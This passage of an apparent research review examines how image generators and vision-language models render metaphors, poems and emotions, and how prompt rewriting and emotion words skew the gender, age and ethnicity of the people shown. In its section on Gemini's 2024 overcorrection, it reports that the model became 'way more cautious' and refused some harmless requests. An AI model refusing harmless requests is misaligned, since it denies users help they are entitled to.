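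The phrases are 100 English noun compounds with a literal and an idiomatic sense, such as "night owl". For each phrase t, a model scores how well it fits a picture of the literal sense, v_lit, and a picture of the idiomatic sense, v_id. If S is the score, the signed bias is

b(t) = S(v_lit, t) − S(v_id, t)

and the Semantic Alignment Gap is the size of that difference, whatever its direction:

Δ(t) = |b(t)|

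A positive b means that the model prefers the literal picture. For "night owl", InternVL3 gave the literal picture 0.92 and the idiomatic one 0.55, so b and Δ were both 0.37. The phrases came without context, so neither picture was wrong, and b measures a preference rather than an error.

Each phrase had two pairs of pictures, one detailed and one made of flat, simple icons. The models' scores were of three types. For three models, the score was the similarity between their internal representations of the phrase and the picture, and for three others it was the probability of answering "yes" rather than "no" when asked whether the two matched. GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet reported their confidence as a number. Gaps are therefore comparable only between models with the same type of score.

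| Model | Type of score | Mean Δ, detailed | Median b, detailed | Mean Δ, icons | Median b, icons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | similarity | 0.245 | +0.241 | 0.178 | +0.162 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | similarity | 0.262 | +0.258 | 0.191 | +0.179 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | similarity | 0.251 | +0.247 | 0.184 | +0.170 |
| InternVL3 (78B) | yes or no | 0.138 | +0.131 | 0.089 | +0.072 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32B) | yes or no | 0.145 | +0.138 | 0.095 | +0.081 |
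| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | yes or no | 0.176 | +0.169 | 0.122 | +0.108 |
| GPT-5 | confidence | 0.065 | +0.058 | 0.021 | +0.014 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | confidence | 0.072 | +0.064 | 0.028 | +0.019 |

All eight models favoured the literal picture, with both kinds of image. The paper concludes that scale alone does not remove this preference, and InternVL3, with 78 billion parameters, still has a clear gap. But among the three yes-or-no models, the gap shrinks as size increases. The study did not compare different sizes of the same model, so it cannot separate the effect of size from other differences.

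The gap was smaller with icons for every model, which the paper interprets as a sign that realistic detail draws attention to the literal sense. However, its "high-fidelity" pictures come from *SemEval-2025 Task 1* (2025), which used the image generator Midjourney to make them in a cartoon-like style, so the study compares flat icons with detailed cartoons, not photographs. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding. For "night owl", the icons lowered the literal score from 0.92 to 0.68 but raised the idiomatic score only from 0.55 to 0.61. Better evidence comes from a separate task, in which models received a short definition of the intended sense and had to pick the right picture out of five. Icons raised the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude from 78.5% to 91.3% on this task, and the other groups improved too, though the icons' simple style may still have helped for reasons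 unrelated to realism.

If a developer used one of these models to judge pictures illustrating a diary entry, the model's bias could lead it to prefer a picture of the stone over one of the exhausted person. The study does not show that the same model would draw the stone if asked to create the picture.

### Poems with an unstated feeling

Poems are closer to personal writing than noun compounds are, because they can convey a feeling without naming it. In *TangPoetryBench*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) had four generators illustrate 320 classical Chinese poems. Every generator received the same request for a traditional Chinese painting, with no explanation of the poem, and 191 people rated the results. The three stronger generators scored about 94 out of 100 for showing the right season and setting, but only 80 to 82 for conveying the poem's emotion.

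Pictures by ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 were the easiest to match to their poems. People picked the right poem out of four 87% of the time, but the model ranked only third in overall quality. Hu and colleagues attribute this gap to literal illustration, which helps viewers identify a poem without adding any feeling. They also suggest that the Chinese raters may have found a Chinese company's pictures easier to recognise.

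The most common emotional failure was a figure whose face was unreadable because it was turned away, distant or hidden. This accounted for 15% of ratings where the poem called for emotion. The researchers think that generators avoid expressive faces because they draw them unreliably. The request for a traditional painting could also be responsible, since such paintings often show small figures in a large landscape.

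Other systems have a language model interpret the poem first. *Do It Yourself (DIY)* (2025) uses a GPT model to assign numerical weights to the words that should stand out, including key metaphors. Extra weight on "stone" would probably make a literal stone more likely. *Crossing Borders* (2025), which illustrates Indian poems, has a GPT model write a description from a graph of the poem's content. Its description of one poem, "A serene garden scene at dawn" with blooming roses and a sense of freshness and calm, would suit many other poems.

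### From an emotion word to a stock symbol

A picture can make a feeling obvious and still lose the author's own image of it. *EmoStory*, a system by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), turns a subject and an emotion word into a sequence of four pictures. It relies on a fixed store of objects for eight emotions, taken from EmoSet, a large collection of images with emotion labels. A language model picks objects that suit the subject and writes an outline, S:

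S = Agent(c, e, T_e)

Here c is the subject, e is the emotion, and T_e is the list of objects for that emotion. Another language model expands the outline into four prompts, and the generator places the objects around the subject. A contented koala appears with sunshine, flowers, a sofa and friends, while a frightening story about a dog may include bats or a human skeleton.

The emotions are easy to recognise. When 38 people compared *EmoStory* with three other systems, it won 74% of the votes for evoking emotion, compared with 14% for the runner-up. An automatic classifier put its emotion accuracy at 70%, but that score is partly circular because the classifier and the lists of objects both come from the work on EmoSet.

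The formula has no term for an author's own words. If an app reduced the diary passage to "a person" and "sadness" before using such a list, it would lose the stone before any picture was planned. The result could be recognisably sad without showing anything specific to this writer's sadness. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that anger often produces fire. They did not design *EmoStory* for personal accounts or test it on any, so their results show how this loss could happen but not how often it does. Emotion labels can help, as they did in the MentalImager study, if a system adds them to an author's words instead of using them alone.

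Language models can also fall back on stock symbols without a fixed list of them. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared visual descriptions that 14 models wrote for 400 briefs, including 20 about emotional or psychological concepts. A model judge compared the descriptions for usefulness, expressiveness and novelty. To score well on novelty, a description had to avoid ideas that other models kept using for the same brief. The paper gives an hourglass for time pressure as an example of a familiar idea. Grok 4.3 scored well above average on usefulness but slightly below average on novelty, so a description can suit a request and still be a cliché. The scores only rank the models against each other, so they don't measure how often stock symbols appear.

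People who saw only the images agreed with the ranking in 142 of 147 clear preferences, although the researchers had first removed images that did not match their descriptions. Much of what makes a picture stale or fresh may therefore come from its description.

Using associated objects can be appropriate when the input is a single word, because there is no author's image to preserve. In *A Computational Approach to Visual Metonymy* (2026), a language model lists things linked to a concept and then describes a scene that evokes the concept without naming it.

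### When the author wants the stone

Some writers want the picture to show the object in their metaphor. One patient with anorexia described a landslide of discarded food, and a picture of a tired woman would not have conveyed what the patient meant.

In *Blending Concepts* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a missing vehicle counts as a failure. The researchers collected 1,500 visual metaphors from Pinterest, such as advertisements and illustrations, and wrote prompts for 11 generators to create similar ones. The short prompts named both halves of each metaphor and its intended meaning. The best generator, GPT Image 1.5, conveyed the meaning 97.6% of the time but combined the two halves in the intended way only 78.1% of the time. The 97.6% is less impressive than it looks because the prompts stated the meaning, which diary entries seldom do.

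Generators did worst when one half of the metaphor was supposed to be left out of the picture for the viewer to infer. They left it out only 18.9% of the time and usually drew both halves. Together with the results from Ma and colleagues, this suggests that generators tend to draw what a prompt names, even when the author wants it left out.

More detailed prompts helped weaker generators most. They raised the open model Z-Image's overall score from 72.4% to 85.9%, but GPT Image 1.5's only from 85.4% to 88.5%. The written step that helped DALL·E 2 so much in 2023 may therefore matter less for the best current generators.

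A picture of a stone on someone's chest could pass the test by Chen and colleagues and fail the one by Ma and colleagues. Which standard is fairer depends on how the writer uses the metaphor. In a passing comparison, such as bread as hard as stone, the object is mentioned only to describe a quality, and Wang and colleagues' raters found that pictures matched the sentence less well when the object was more visible (a correlation of −0.60). But a writer who keeps returning to the stone, and describes its edges and how cold it is, probably wants it in the picture.

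None of these tests varied how much the metaphor mattered to its author, so they can't show whether models take that into account. A test could use two versions of the same diary entry, one that mentions the stone in passing and one that develops it over several sentences, and give each to a model many times. A model that drew the stone equally often for both would have an interpretive bias.

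## How prompt rewriting adds gender, age and ethnicity

A rewriter that turns the diary entry about a stone on the chest into an image prompt also has to describe the writer, whose gender, age and ethnicity the text leaves open. Most studies of this step use short prompts about jobs and everyday activities, and none uses people's accounts of their own feelings. They show how rewriting can change who appears in a picture, but they don't measure how often this happens with diary entries.

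### Skew in pictures of 256 occupations

Park and colleagues built a test set named COMPBIAS, which has 1,024 prompts. It takes 256 occupations through four levels of detail.

| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occupation alone | "an accountant" |
| 2 | One demographic attribute added | "Male accountant" |
| 3 | An activity or setting added as well | "a male accountant is preparing financial reports" |
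| 4 | Level 1 expanded by a language model | a long description with a tailored suit, ledgers and a city skyline |

Eight image generators generated ten pictures for each prompt. Four of them (SANA, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) process prompts with a built-in large language model. The other four, two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, use older text encoders, which turn a prompt into numbers but cannot follow instructions about it. Another model, Llama 3.2, labelled the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the main person in each picture.

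The researchers scored the labels with a measure called Fair Discrepancy. For one prompt and one attribute, it is

bias = ‖p − u‖₂ / √(1 − 1/N)

Here N is the number of categories, p lists the share of pictures in each category, and u lists equal shares. The top of the fraction is the straight-line distance between the two lists, and the bottom scales the result to run from 0 to 1. Suppose that nine of ten pictures show men and one shows a woman:

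p − u = (0.9, 0.1) − (0.5, 0.5) = (0.4, −0.4)

‖p − u‖₂ = √(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.566

bias = 0.566 / √0.5 ≈ 0.8

Ten men would score 1, and five men and five women would score 0. Nine women and one man would also score 0.8, since the measure ignores which gender is in the majority. The researchers score each prompt separately and then average the scores, so opposite stereotypes do not cancel out. A generator that always draws engineers as men and nurses as women scores 1, even if it draws as many women as men overall.

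With only ten pictures per prompt, chance alone produces some skew. A generator that picked each person's gender by a fair coin toss would have an average score of about 0.25. The actual scores were far higher. Qwen-Image averaged 0.925 for gender, so about 96% of its pictures for a typical prompt showed the same gender.

Park and colleagues conclude that systems with built-in language models are more biased than the others, but the ranking changes with the model used as judge, which weakens the evidence. The table gives results for six of the generators, first with InternVL3 as judge and then with GPT-4o.

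| Generator | Built-in language model | Occupation alone (InternVL3) | Expanded prompt (InternVL3) | Overall (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | no | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | no | 0.756 | 0.841 | 0.748 |
| FLUX.1-dev | no | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | no | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.886 |
| SANA 1.5 | yes | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-Image | yes | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.897 |

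GPT-4o ranked FLUX.1 Kontext above SANA. SANA also fell below Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with a score of 0.685 against 0.699, when the researchers divided age into young, middle-aged and older adults. Qwen-Image scored highest each time, but one model is not enough to draw conclusions about a whole family of models.

### Removing the system prompt

Even a stable gap between the two families would not show that language models cause the skew, because SANA and Stable Diffusion also differ in their training images, size and tuning. A better test changes only one part of a single system, as Park and colleagues did by removing the system prompt from SANA and Qwen-Image.

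Neither system prompt mentions gender. Qwen-Image's prompt includes an instruction to describe the colour, shape, size, texture and position of things in the image. SANA's prompt includes an instruction to write an "Enhanced prompt" with similar details, along with examples such as a sleeping cat rewritten as a small, fluffy white cat on a sunny windowsill.

Without these instructions, the language models' own associations weakened considerably. The researchers had a model choose between sentences such as "He is a {occupation}" and "She is a {occupation}". Its choices became neutral for 27% of the occupations that had leaned male and 36% of those that had leaned female.

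Removing the system prompts barely reduced the bias in the pictures. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA, where the gender score rose slightly. Most of the bias in these two systems must therefore come from something else, such as the language model itself, the generator or the training pictures, although the paper describes system prompts as "a primary driver" of the bias.

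The researchers also looked for the bias in text. SANA's language model, Gemma-2, normally passes on numbers rather than text, so they gave it the usual instructions and had it write ten descriptions for each prompt. They counted a prompt's descriptions as leaning male or female if more than half of them did, and applied the same rule to its ten pictures. For "A farmer", all ten descriptions used male words and all ten pictures showed men. Text and pictures agreed for 64% of the occupation prompts, and for 55% and 53% of the prompts at the second and third levels.

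Agreement of 64% may not be much better than chance. If 70% of occupations leaned male in the text and 70% in the pictures, the two would agree for 58% of occupations even if the text and pictures were unrelated (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). SANA's generator also never receives the written descriptions, so Park and colleagues call them a "diagnostic probe" of what the language model passes on, not a copy of it.

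### What rewriters put in

When a separate model rewrites a prompt, the details it adds are visible in the new text. For the fourth level of COMPBIAS, the language model Qwen2.5-7B expanded each occupation into a description. It gave "a cab driver" a "weathered face" and the pronoun "his". A home health aide became a woman in her late 40s, a credit analyst a woman in her late 20s, and an agricultural scientist a middle-aged man with a trimmed beard and glasses. Other expansions, including the one for an actor, did not specify gender.

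With InternVL3 as judge, the pictures from all six generators in the table were more skewed when the prompts were expanded. The increase was largest for the two Stable Diffusion models, which had been the least skewed before expansion. Because each generator drew the same occupations with and without the expansion, this comparison is better evidence about rewriting than the one between families. With the original judge, Llama 3.2, the score also rose for Qwen-Image, from 0.859 to 0.940, but fell slightly for SANA.

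The design may exaggerate the effect, though, because all ten pictures for each occupation came from one expanded prompt. Once that prompt described the health aide as a woman, all ten pictures were almost certain to show women. A product that rewrites every request might write "woman" one time and "man" the next, so its pictures would vary more. To measure the rewriter's default, a researcher would have to rewrite each prompt many times and count the results.

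In *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, Alsudais (2025) had DALL·E 3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro draw people from 206 countries doing five everyday things: cooking, drinking coffee, jogging, playing football and working on a laptop. OpenAI's commercial rewriter revised the prompts for DALL·E 3. OpenAI returned the revised prompts with the pictures, so he could compare them with his originals.

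The revised prompts often specified gender, age and ethnicity. Among the words that were not in the original requests, "diverse" was the most frequent, and "man", "woman", "traditional" and "Asian" were in the top ten. A request for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking at home became "a Middle-Eastern couple, wearing traditional Saudi Arabian attire", in a kitchen with geometric patterns. The rewriter also made the couple happy and gave them "fond smiles". Words for love, warmth and joy recurred across the revised prompts, although the requests had not mentioned a mood. Similar changes to a flat or uneasy account of cooking with a partner would change what the account was about.

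The word "traditional" appeared in 88.5% of the revised prompts for cooking, 31.5% of those for coffee, and 1% of those for laptop work. It appeared in 50.3% of the prompts for pictures that showed traditional clothing and 16.6% of the prompts for other pictures. This difference may not be a direct effect of the rewriting, because the comparison pools all five activities. Most cooking prompts contained the word, sometimes to describe the food, and pictures of cooking may show traditional clothing for other reasons.

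Other figures in the study suggest the rewriter was only part of the cause. The word was almost three times as common in revised prompts for cooking as in those for coffee, yet traditional clothes appeared in 45% of the two systems' cooking pictures and 42% of their coffee pictures. Only 4% of revised football prompts contained the word, but 23% of football pictures showed such clothes. Gemini returned no revised prompts, yet 26% of its pictures showed people in traditional clothes, compared with 31% for DALL·E 3. Because the study used one picture per country and activity, its results are much more informative about regions than about any single country. In the Middle East and North Africa, 70% of pictures showed traditional clothing.

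Rewriters also change the language of a request. According to *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026), DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user wrote in. A newer OpenAI generator, GPT-Image, translated some prompts and left others in the original language. Translation can force a choice of gender. Finnish and Turkish use one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a rewriter that translates a Finnish diary entry into English has to choose between them or avoid gendered pronouns.

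Two examples from the same paper show that prompt rewriting can both add and remove details. GPT-Image turned a request in Ukrainian for a party in Ukraine into a scene in a Ukrainian-style courtyard with garlands and yellow-blue ribbons. DALL·E 3 turned "an opposition politician in Australia" into "A generic politician in Australia, with neutral features." Despite its cautious wording, the second rewrite removed "opposition", the only detail the user had given about the politician besides the country.

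### Rewriting when the user has a picture in mind

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, report an experiment in which participants knew what the image should look like, as someone describing a memory usually does. In December 2023, 1,893 participants each saw a target image and tried to reproduce it by writing at least ten prompts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3 with its usual prompt rewriting, or DALL·E 3 with a hidden instruction to leave prompts unchanged. Participants did not know that their prompts might be rewritten.

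DALL·E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than DALL·E 2 on a scale of similarity to the target when rewriting was discouraged, but only 0.0069 higher when rewriting was on, so the rewriting cancelled about 58% of the benefit of the better generator. The researchers read the revised prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or subtly changed what the participant meant.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the rewriting caused the loss. The loss may be larger than measured, because some rewriting continued even with the hidden instruction. But the targets were business images, graphic designs and photographs of buildings, and the researchers measured overall similarity, not who appeared in the pictures. A user with no fixed picture in mind might welcome the extra detail. The systems are three years old, and a newer rewriter may follow instructions more closely.

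### Using rewriting to correct the skew

If a language model can add a default, it can also add variety. Park and colleagues propose a method, FAIRPRO, that has the built-in language model write a new system prompt for every request. It works as follows:

1. The system inserts the user's prompt, such as "a dental assistant", into a fixed instruction about fairness.
2. The language model identifies stereotypes that the default system prompt might bring out, such as the assumption that dental assistants are women.
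3. It writes a replacement system prompt, which in this case asks for details of clothing, tools and surroundings and warns against gender stereotypes.
4. The language model encodes the user's prompt together with the replacement, and the generator draws the picture as usual.

If m is the fixed instruction and u the user's prompt, then

s_fair = LM(m, u)

e = f(u; s_fair)

where LM is the language model writing text and f is the same model turning text into the embedding e. No part of the system needs retraining, and the extra step takes about 1.6 seconds.

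| | Default | No system prompt | FAIRPRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANA, gender | 0.906 | 0.916 | 0.771 |
| SANA, age | 0.946 | 0.942 | 0.933 |
| SANA, ethnicity | 0.828 | 0.799 | 0.709 |
| SANA, average of four attributes | 0.876 | 0.867 | 0.790 |
| Qwen-Image, gender | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.816 |
| Qwen-Image, age | 0.978 | 0.966 | 0.958 |
| Qwen-Image, ethnicity | 0.826 | 0.809 | 0.741 |
| Qwen-Image, average of four attributes | 0.902 | 0.890 | 0.844 |

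FAIRPRO reduced the skew more than removing the system prompt did, but much of it remained. In SANA, the share of pictures showing the more common gender for a typical prompt fell from about 95% to 89%. The age skew barely changed, partly because the target was equal shares of young people, adults and old people, which doesn't suit pictures of surgeons and judges. SANA's pictures also matched their prompts slightly less well than before.

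The correction had to be specific to the user's prompt. With a general call for fairness, bias on the occupation prompts rose slightly, from 0.857 to 0.872 in SANA and from 0.859 to 0.880 in Qwen-Image. Dai and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions for a "bias-aware prompt editor", a general one and a specific one, which includes the stereotype to avoid. Only the general version includes an instruction to preserve "the core subject and scene", which a diary writer would care about most.

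Asking for diversity in the prompt can replace one skew with another. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) compared plain prompts for five occupations with versions that requested diversity. For chief executives, Grok-2 drew ten men with the plain prompt and ten women with the diversity prompt. Both sets would score 1 on Fair Discrepancy. Imagen 4.0's chief executives went from all White to none White, while FLUX.1-dev drew only women as nurses with either prompt. Each result comes from ten pictures, so small shifts mean little, but a complete reversal is unlikely to be chance.

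A more reliable approach is to give each picture its own description. Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, had ChatGPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral analyse a prompt for likely biases and write up to four new prompts, each for a different picture. For job prompts, rewriting raised the share of people drawn by Stable Diffusion 3.5 who were not white from 25% to between 47% and 57%, depending on the language model. Twelve of the original prompts produced four pictures with only one gender. After rewriting, the underrepresented gender was still missing for seven prompts with Llama, two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

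The better rewriters described particular people. The weaker ones tended to add the word "diverse", which a picture of one person cannot show, or to replace a single subject with a diverse group. Using a group is a clumsy way to handle a job prompt, and it would contradict a diary entry about being alone.

The method also depends on the language model correctly predicting what the generator will draw. The language models did not predict that the generators would draw mostly women for a prompt about an emotional person. The rewritten prompts varied the emotion, age and ethnicity, but varied gender only a little.

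### Gemini's overcorrection in 2024

The best-known failure of this kind of correction happened in Google's Gemini app. On 23 February, Raghavan (2024) wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had paused the app's generation of images of people, launched three weeks earlier, because some images were "inaccurate or even offensive". Images posted on social media had shown Black German soldiers from the Second World War and Asian founding fathers of the United States.

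Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave two causes, quoted in Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range." The model had also become "way more cautious" and refused some harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses had "shown bias", according to Michigan Public (2024). That description fits, even though the aim was to reduce bias, because the pictures leaned in one direction without being asked to.

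Raghavan attributes the failure to tuning, which could act on a rewriter, the generator or both. The incident shows that a correction can override the facts of a request, but it doesn't establish that prompt rewriting was responsible.

Peinl took five prompts from the posts about Gemini to test whether his language models would repeat Gemini's mistake. They mostly did not, although Mistral's rewritten prompt specified three women among four kings of England and ChatGPT's specified a female pope. Stable Diffusion drew a Black pope rather than a female one, possibly because ChatGPT's prompt also mentioned a blend of cultures.

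Rewriting caused more problems with five long, detailed prompts from a site where people share AI pictures. For a prompt describing a soldier with a gun, a language model flagged the gun as a problem, and Mistral produced four female soldiers. ChatGPT emphasized the birds in one prompt so much that the generator drew people with bird heads. Peinl suggests adding an instruction to leave elaborate prompts unchanged. Five prompts are too few to show how often such problems occur, but they matter for personal writing, which usually contains more detail than "a firefighter" and so gives a rewriting model more to flag or replace.

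### Leaving clear requests alone

The Boogu Team argue for a different kind of rewriter. In *Boogu-Image-0.1*, they describe it as a translator and not an enhancer. It should work out what the user wants and put that in terms the generator can use. When a prompt is already clear and free of conflicts, it should leave the prompt essentially unchanged. If r is the rewriter and u a clear prompt, the rule is

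r(u) ≈ u

They say that a rewriter built this way "can only help and never hurt". They criticise rewriters that expand every prompt, because the added text can include invented details that depart from the request. Jahani and colleagues' experiment supports this criticism, since participants who knew what they wanted did better when the system did not rewrite their prompts.

The rule is hard to apply because someone has to judge which prompts are clear. The Boogu Team's example of a good rewrite starts from "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" and adds a navy chalkboard, a shopping cart and a rocket. The team considers the short request underspecified, and for a poster it is. But by the same standard, nearly every diary entry is underspecified because it leaves out the writer's face, so the rule could be read as allowing a translator to add one.

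When the rewriter adds nothing about people's appearance, the image generator uses its own defaults, so the picture still isn't neutral. In Peinl's test, Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew 61% men and 75% white people when given the job prompts without rewriting.

### When the author is the person in the picture

Most of these corrections assume that the picture shows no one in particular. "An accountant" could be anyone, so it makes sense to vary the person across pictures. But "I could not get out of bed after she left" is about one person, who has a gender, an age and a face but did not mention them. 9to5Google's *Google explains how it got Gemini image generation ‘wrong’* reports that Raghavan, in his post about Gemini, treated requests for a specific type of person, such as "a Black teacher in a classroom", as a separate case. A first-person text also calls for a specific person, but without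 identifying them.

Some simple arithmetic shows why variety does not solve this. Suppose that a share q of an app's writers are women and the rest are men, and that the rewriter describes the writer as a woman in a share p of cases without knowing who wrote the text. The chance that the gender in the picture matches the writer's is

M = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If the rewriter varies gender evenly, p and M are both 0.5, whatever the mix of writers. Its Fair Discrepancy score is a perfect 0, but it chooses the wrong gender for about half of its users. If 70% of the writers are women and the rewriter always writes "a woman", M rises to 0.7, but the score is 1 and every man is shown as a woman. Ethnicity is harder to match because it has more categories. With seven equally likely categories, a picture would match its author about one time in seven.

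Variety spreads the errors more fairly between groups, while a default can make fewer errors in total by placing them all on the minority. Neither gives most writers a reliable picture of themselves, because the system needs to know something about the writer to do that. In the study of Chinese students' accounts of distress, for example, the researchers told GPT-4o which gender to draw.

A commercial app could ask writers a short question about their appearance before it draws, or let them describe themselves once and reuse the answer. Either would also keep the author looking the same from one picture to the next, whereas a rewriter that varied people at random would give someone who illustrates a diary every week a new body each time. But stored details can be wrong for a given text. A man of 60 may write about the week his father left, when he was nine, so the rewriter would have to take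 his age from the story and only the rest from the stored details. The "I" of a poem may also be someone other than the poet.

Some texts can be illustrated without showing the author. The diary passage could become a picture of what the writer sees from bed, with the ceiling, the window and the ringing phone. Showing the writer from behind or under a blanket also avoids a face, though hair, hands and body shape can still suggest a gender or an age. Both approaches leave out the writer's facial expression, which is a loss when the writer wants others to see it.

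Adding these traits to other people in the text raises a different problem. The text gives the gender of the writer's brother but not his age or ethnicity. If a rewriter varied the two siblings' traits separately, it could make them look unrelated, which some siblings do, but the writer didn't mention it. The text also mentions a "she" who left, and a wrong guess about who she was would change the story as well as her face.

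## How emotion words change who is shown

If a rewriter describes a diary writer only as "a sad person", the image generator has to supply a face, and the word "sad" affects which faces it tends to draw. Most of the evidence comes from prompts with a single emotion word, not from personal accounts.

### Faces for six emotions

In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight openly available image generators, four from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. The prompts followed the pattern "A photorealistic portrait of a sad person, front-facing", with one of six emotion words or, in the neutral version, none. Each generator made 1,000 faces per prompt, for a total of 56,000. The FairFace classifier estimated the gender, race and age group of each face, and four other models together rated its attractiveness as low, medium or high.

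| Prompt | Male | White | Aged 40 to 59 | Low attractiveness | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57.6% | 49.0% | 7.5% | 3.4% | – |
| Happy | 57.7% | 42.7% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 0.17 |
| Sad | 73.9% | 72.7% | 19.9% | 20.6% | 0.24 |
| Surprised | 79.5% | 83.9% | 0.4% | 20.4% | 0.27 |
| Fearful | 73.3% | 81.8% | 21.0% | 27.2% | 0.31 |
| Disgusted | 90.8% | 81.4% | 40.8% | 46.0% | 0.38 |
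| Angry | 95.4% | 63.1% | 53.8% | 17.3% | 0.48 |

All four negative emotions produced more men, more White people and more middle-aged people than the neutral prompt. The prompts differed by only one word, and each row contains 8,000 faces, so this is strong evidence that the emotion word caused the shift in these generators. The share of Asian faces fell from 26.3% with the neutral prompt to 10.6% for sadness and about 2% for anger and disgust.

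The size of the shift depends on the emotion. Most angry people were over 40, but 79% of sad people were still under 40. A 55-year-old who asks for a picture of a sad person would therefore usually get someone much younger.

The shift towards men is surprising for sadness and fear, because people tend to associate both with women. Wei and colleagues point out that text-only language models repeat that stereotype, but these generators drew more men for every negative emotion. The researchers suggest the generators learned a crude link between unpleasant feelings and older White men. Surprise only partly fits this explanation. It also produced more men and more White people, but it isn't clearly unpleasant and it made faces younger. The researchers think an emotion's intensity may matter too, but they took intensity from psychological theory and did not measure it in the training data.

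Individual generators also differed widely from the averages. With the neutral prompt, 95% of SANA's faces were female, compared with 3% for Proteus, a model based on Stable Diffusion. The prompt's language can also affect the gender shown. Kolors, a Chinese generator, drew women in 46% of pictures for the neutral prompt in English and 0.3% for the same prompt in Chinese.

### How total variation distance works

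The last column of the table uses total variation distance, or TVD, which measures how much two distributions differ. If P and Q give the share of faces in each category i, then

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − Qᵢ|

For race, the shares with the neutral prompt and with "sad" were as follows:

| | White | Black | Asian | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 49.0% | 8.0% | 26.3% | 16.7% |
| Sad | 72.7% | 2.7% | 10.6% | 14.1% |

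TVD = ½ (0.237 + 0.053 + 0.157 + 0.026) ≈ 0.24

This means about 24 of every 100 neutral faces would have to change category to match the sad ones. A TVD of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Fair Discrepancy compares pictures with a reference that gives each category an equal share. Here the reference is the same generator's output for the neutral prompt, so the distance measures what the emotion word changed and leaves out the skew that was already there.

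Like Fair Discrepancy, TVD measures the size of a shift but not its direction. Wei and colleagues also scored each generator separately on gender, race and age, then averaged the scores. This is why happiness could score 0.17 even though the overall share of men barely changed. Pooling the eight generators' pictures first reduces the average distance for happiness to about 0.07.

The researchers also replaced "sad" with "unhappy", which most people treat as interchangeable. The gender and race of the writers shown hardly changed, but their faces tended to be older, and in one generator, FLUX, their ages changed considerably.

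### Young Black women

Only 1.3% of the faces made from the neutral prompt were young Black women, with "young" meaning under 40. If age, gender and race were unrelated in the world's population, the expected share would be 5.3%:

0.627 (under 40) × 0.497 (female) × 0.169 (Black) ≈ 0.053

Four of the eight generators drew no young Black women in 1,000 attempts. Only one, Wan2.1, exceeded the expected share, with 6.4%.

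Checking race and gender separately could miss some of this bias. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew Black people in 13.9% of neutral pictures and women in 17.2%, and nearly everyone was young. If race and gender had been independent, about 2.3% of its faces would have been young Black women, but the actual share was 0.6%.

Sadness probably makes young Black women even rarer in the images. Only 2.7% of the sad faces were Black and 26% were female, so if race and gender were unrelated, fewer than 1% would be Black women of any age. Happiness, by contrast, raised the share of Black faces from 8.0% to 19.2%. A young Black woman illustrating her diary might therefore see people who look like her mainly in the images for good weeks.

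Older people were scarcer still. Only 41 of the 8,000 neutral faces looked 60 or over, and none of those was a Black woman.

### Why faces became less attractive

Negative emotions also lowered the attractiveness ratings. Either the generator drew different people, or the rating models gave lower scores to faces with unhappy expressions. The results point to different explanations for anger and disgust.

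Much of the increase in low ratings for anger seems to come from age. The models gave low ratings to 18.1% of middle-aged neutral faces but 2.4% of young ones, and the anger prompt replaced many young faces with middle-aged ones. Among middle-aged faces, anger raised the share of low ratings by 2.6 percentage points. Disgust raised it by about 32 points among both young and middle-aged faces, so age cannot be the main reason for that increase. The wrinkled nose and raised lip of a disgusted expression may be enough to lower the rating.

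Disgust raised the share of low ratings more for women (47.6 percentage points) than for men (38.5 percentage points). Wei and colleagues treat comparisons between the sexes as only indicative because the rating models made mistakes on 22.7% of real women's faces and 9.3% of real men's. They also note that the models tended to overrate women, so misrating is less likely to explain the gap.

### Hidden and ambiguous faces

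When the software could not find a face in a picture, the researchers discarded it and generated another. This happened most with fear, because several generators often drew people covering their faces with both hands. The researchers discarded 29.1% of the fearful pictures from Wan2.1 and 20.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Across the eight generators, the average discard rate was 7.5% for fear, 1.6% for sadness and 0.4% for the neutral prompt.

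The discarded pictures can't explain the shift towards men. Even if every discarded fearful picture had shown a woman, at least 65% of the fearful people would have been men, compared with about 58% for the neutral prompt. But the audit does leave out pictures of people with their faces in their hands, which could suit a diary entry about despair.

FairFace has only two gender labels, so it labels even an androgynous face male or female. Wei and colleagues therefore describe faces as "male-coded" or "female-coded", meaning how a face looks, not anyone's identity. FairFace identified the intended gender in 99% of a set of generated test faces, but the prompts for those faces specified a gender. Faces generated from prompts that don't, such as "a fearful person", may be more ambiguous.

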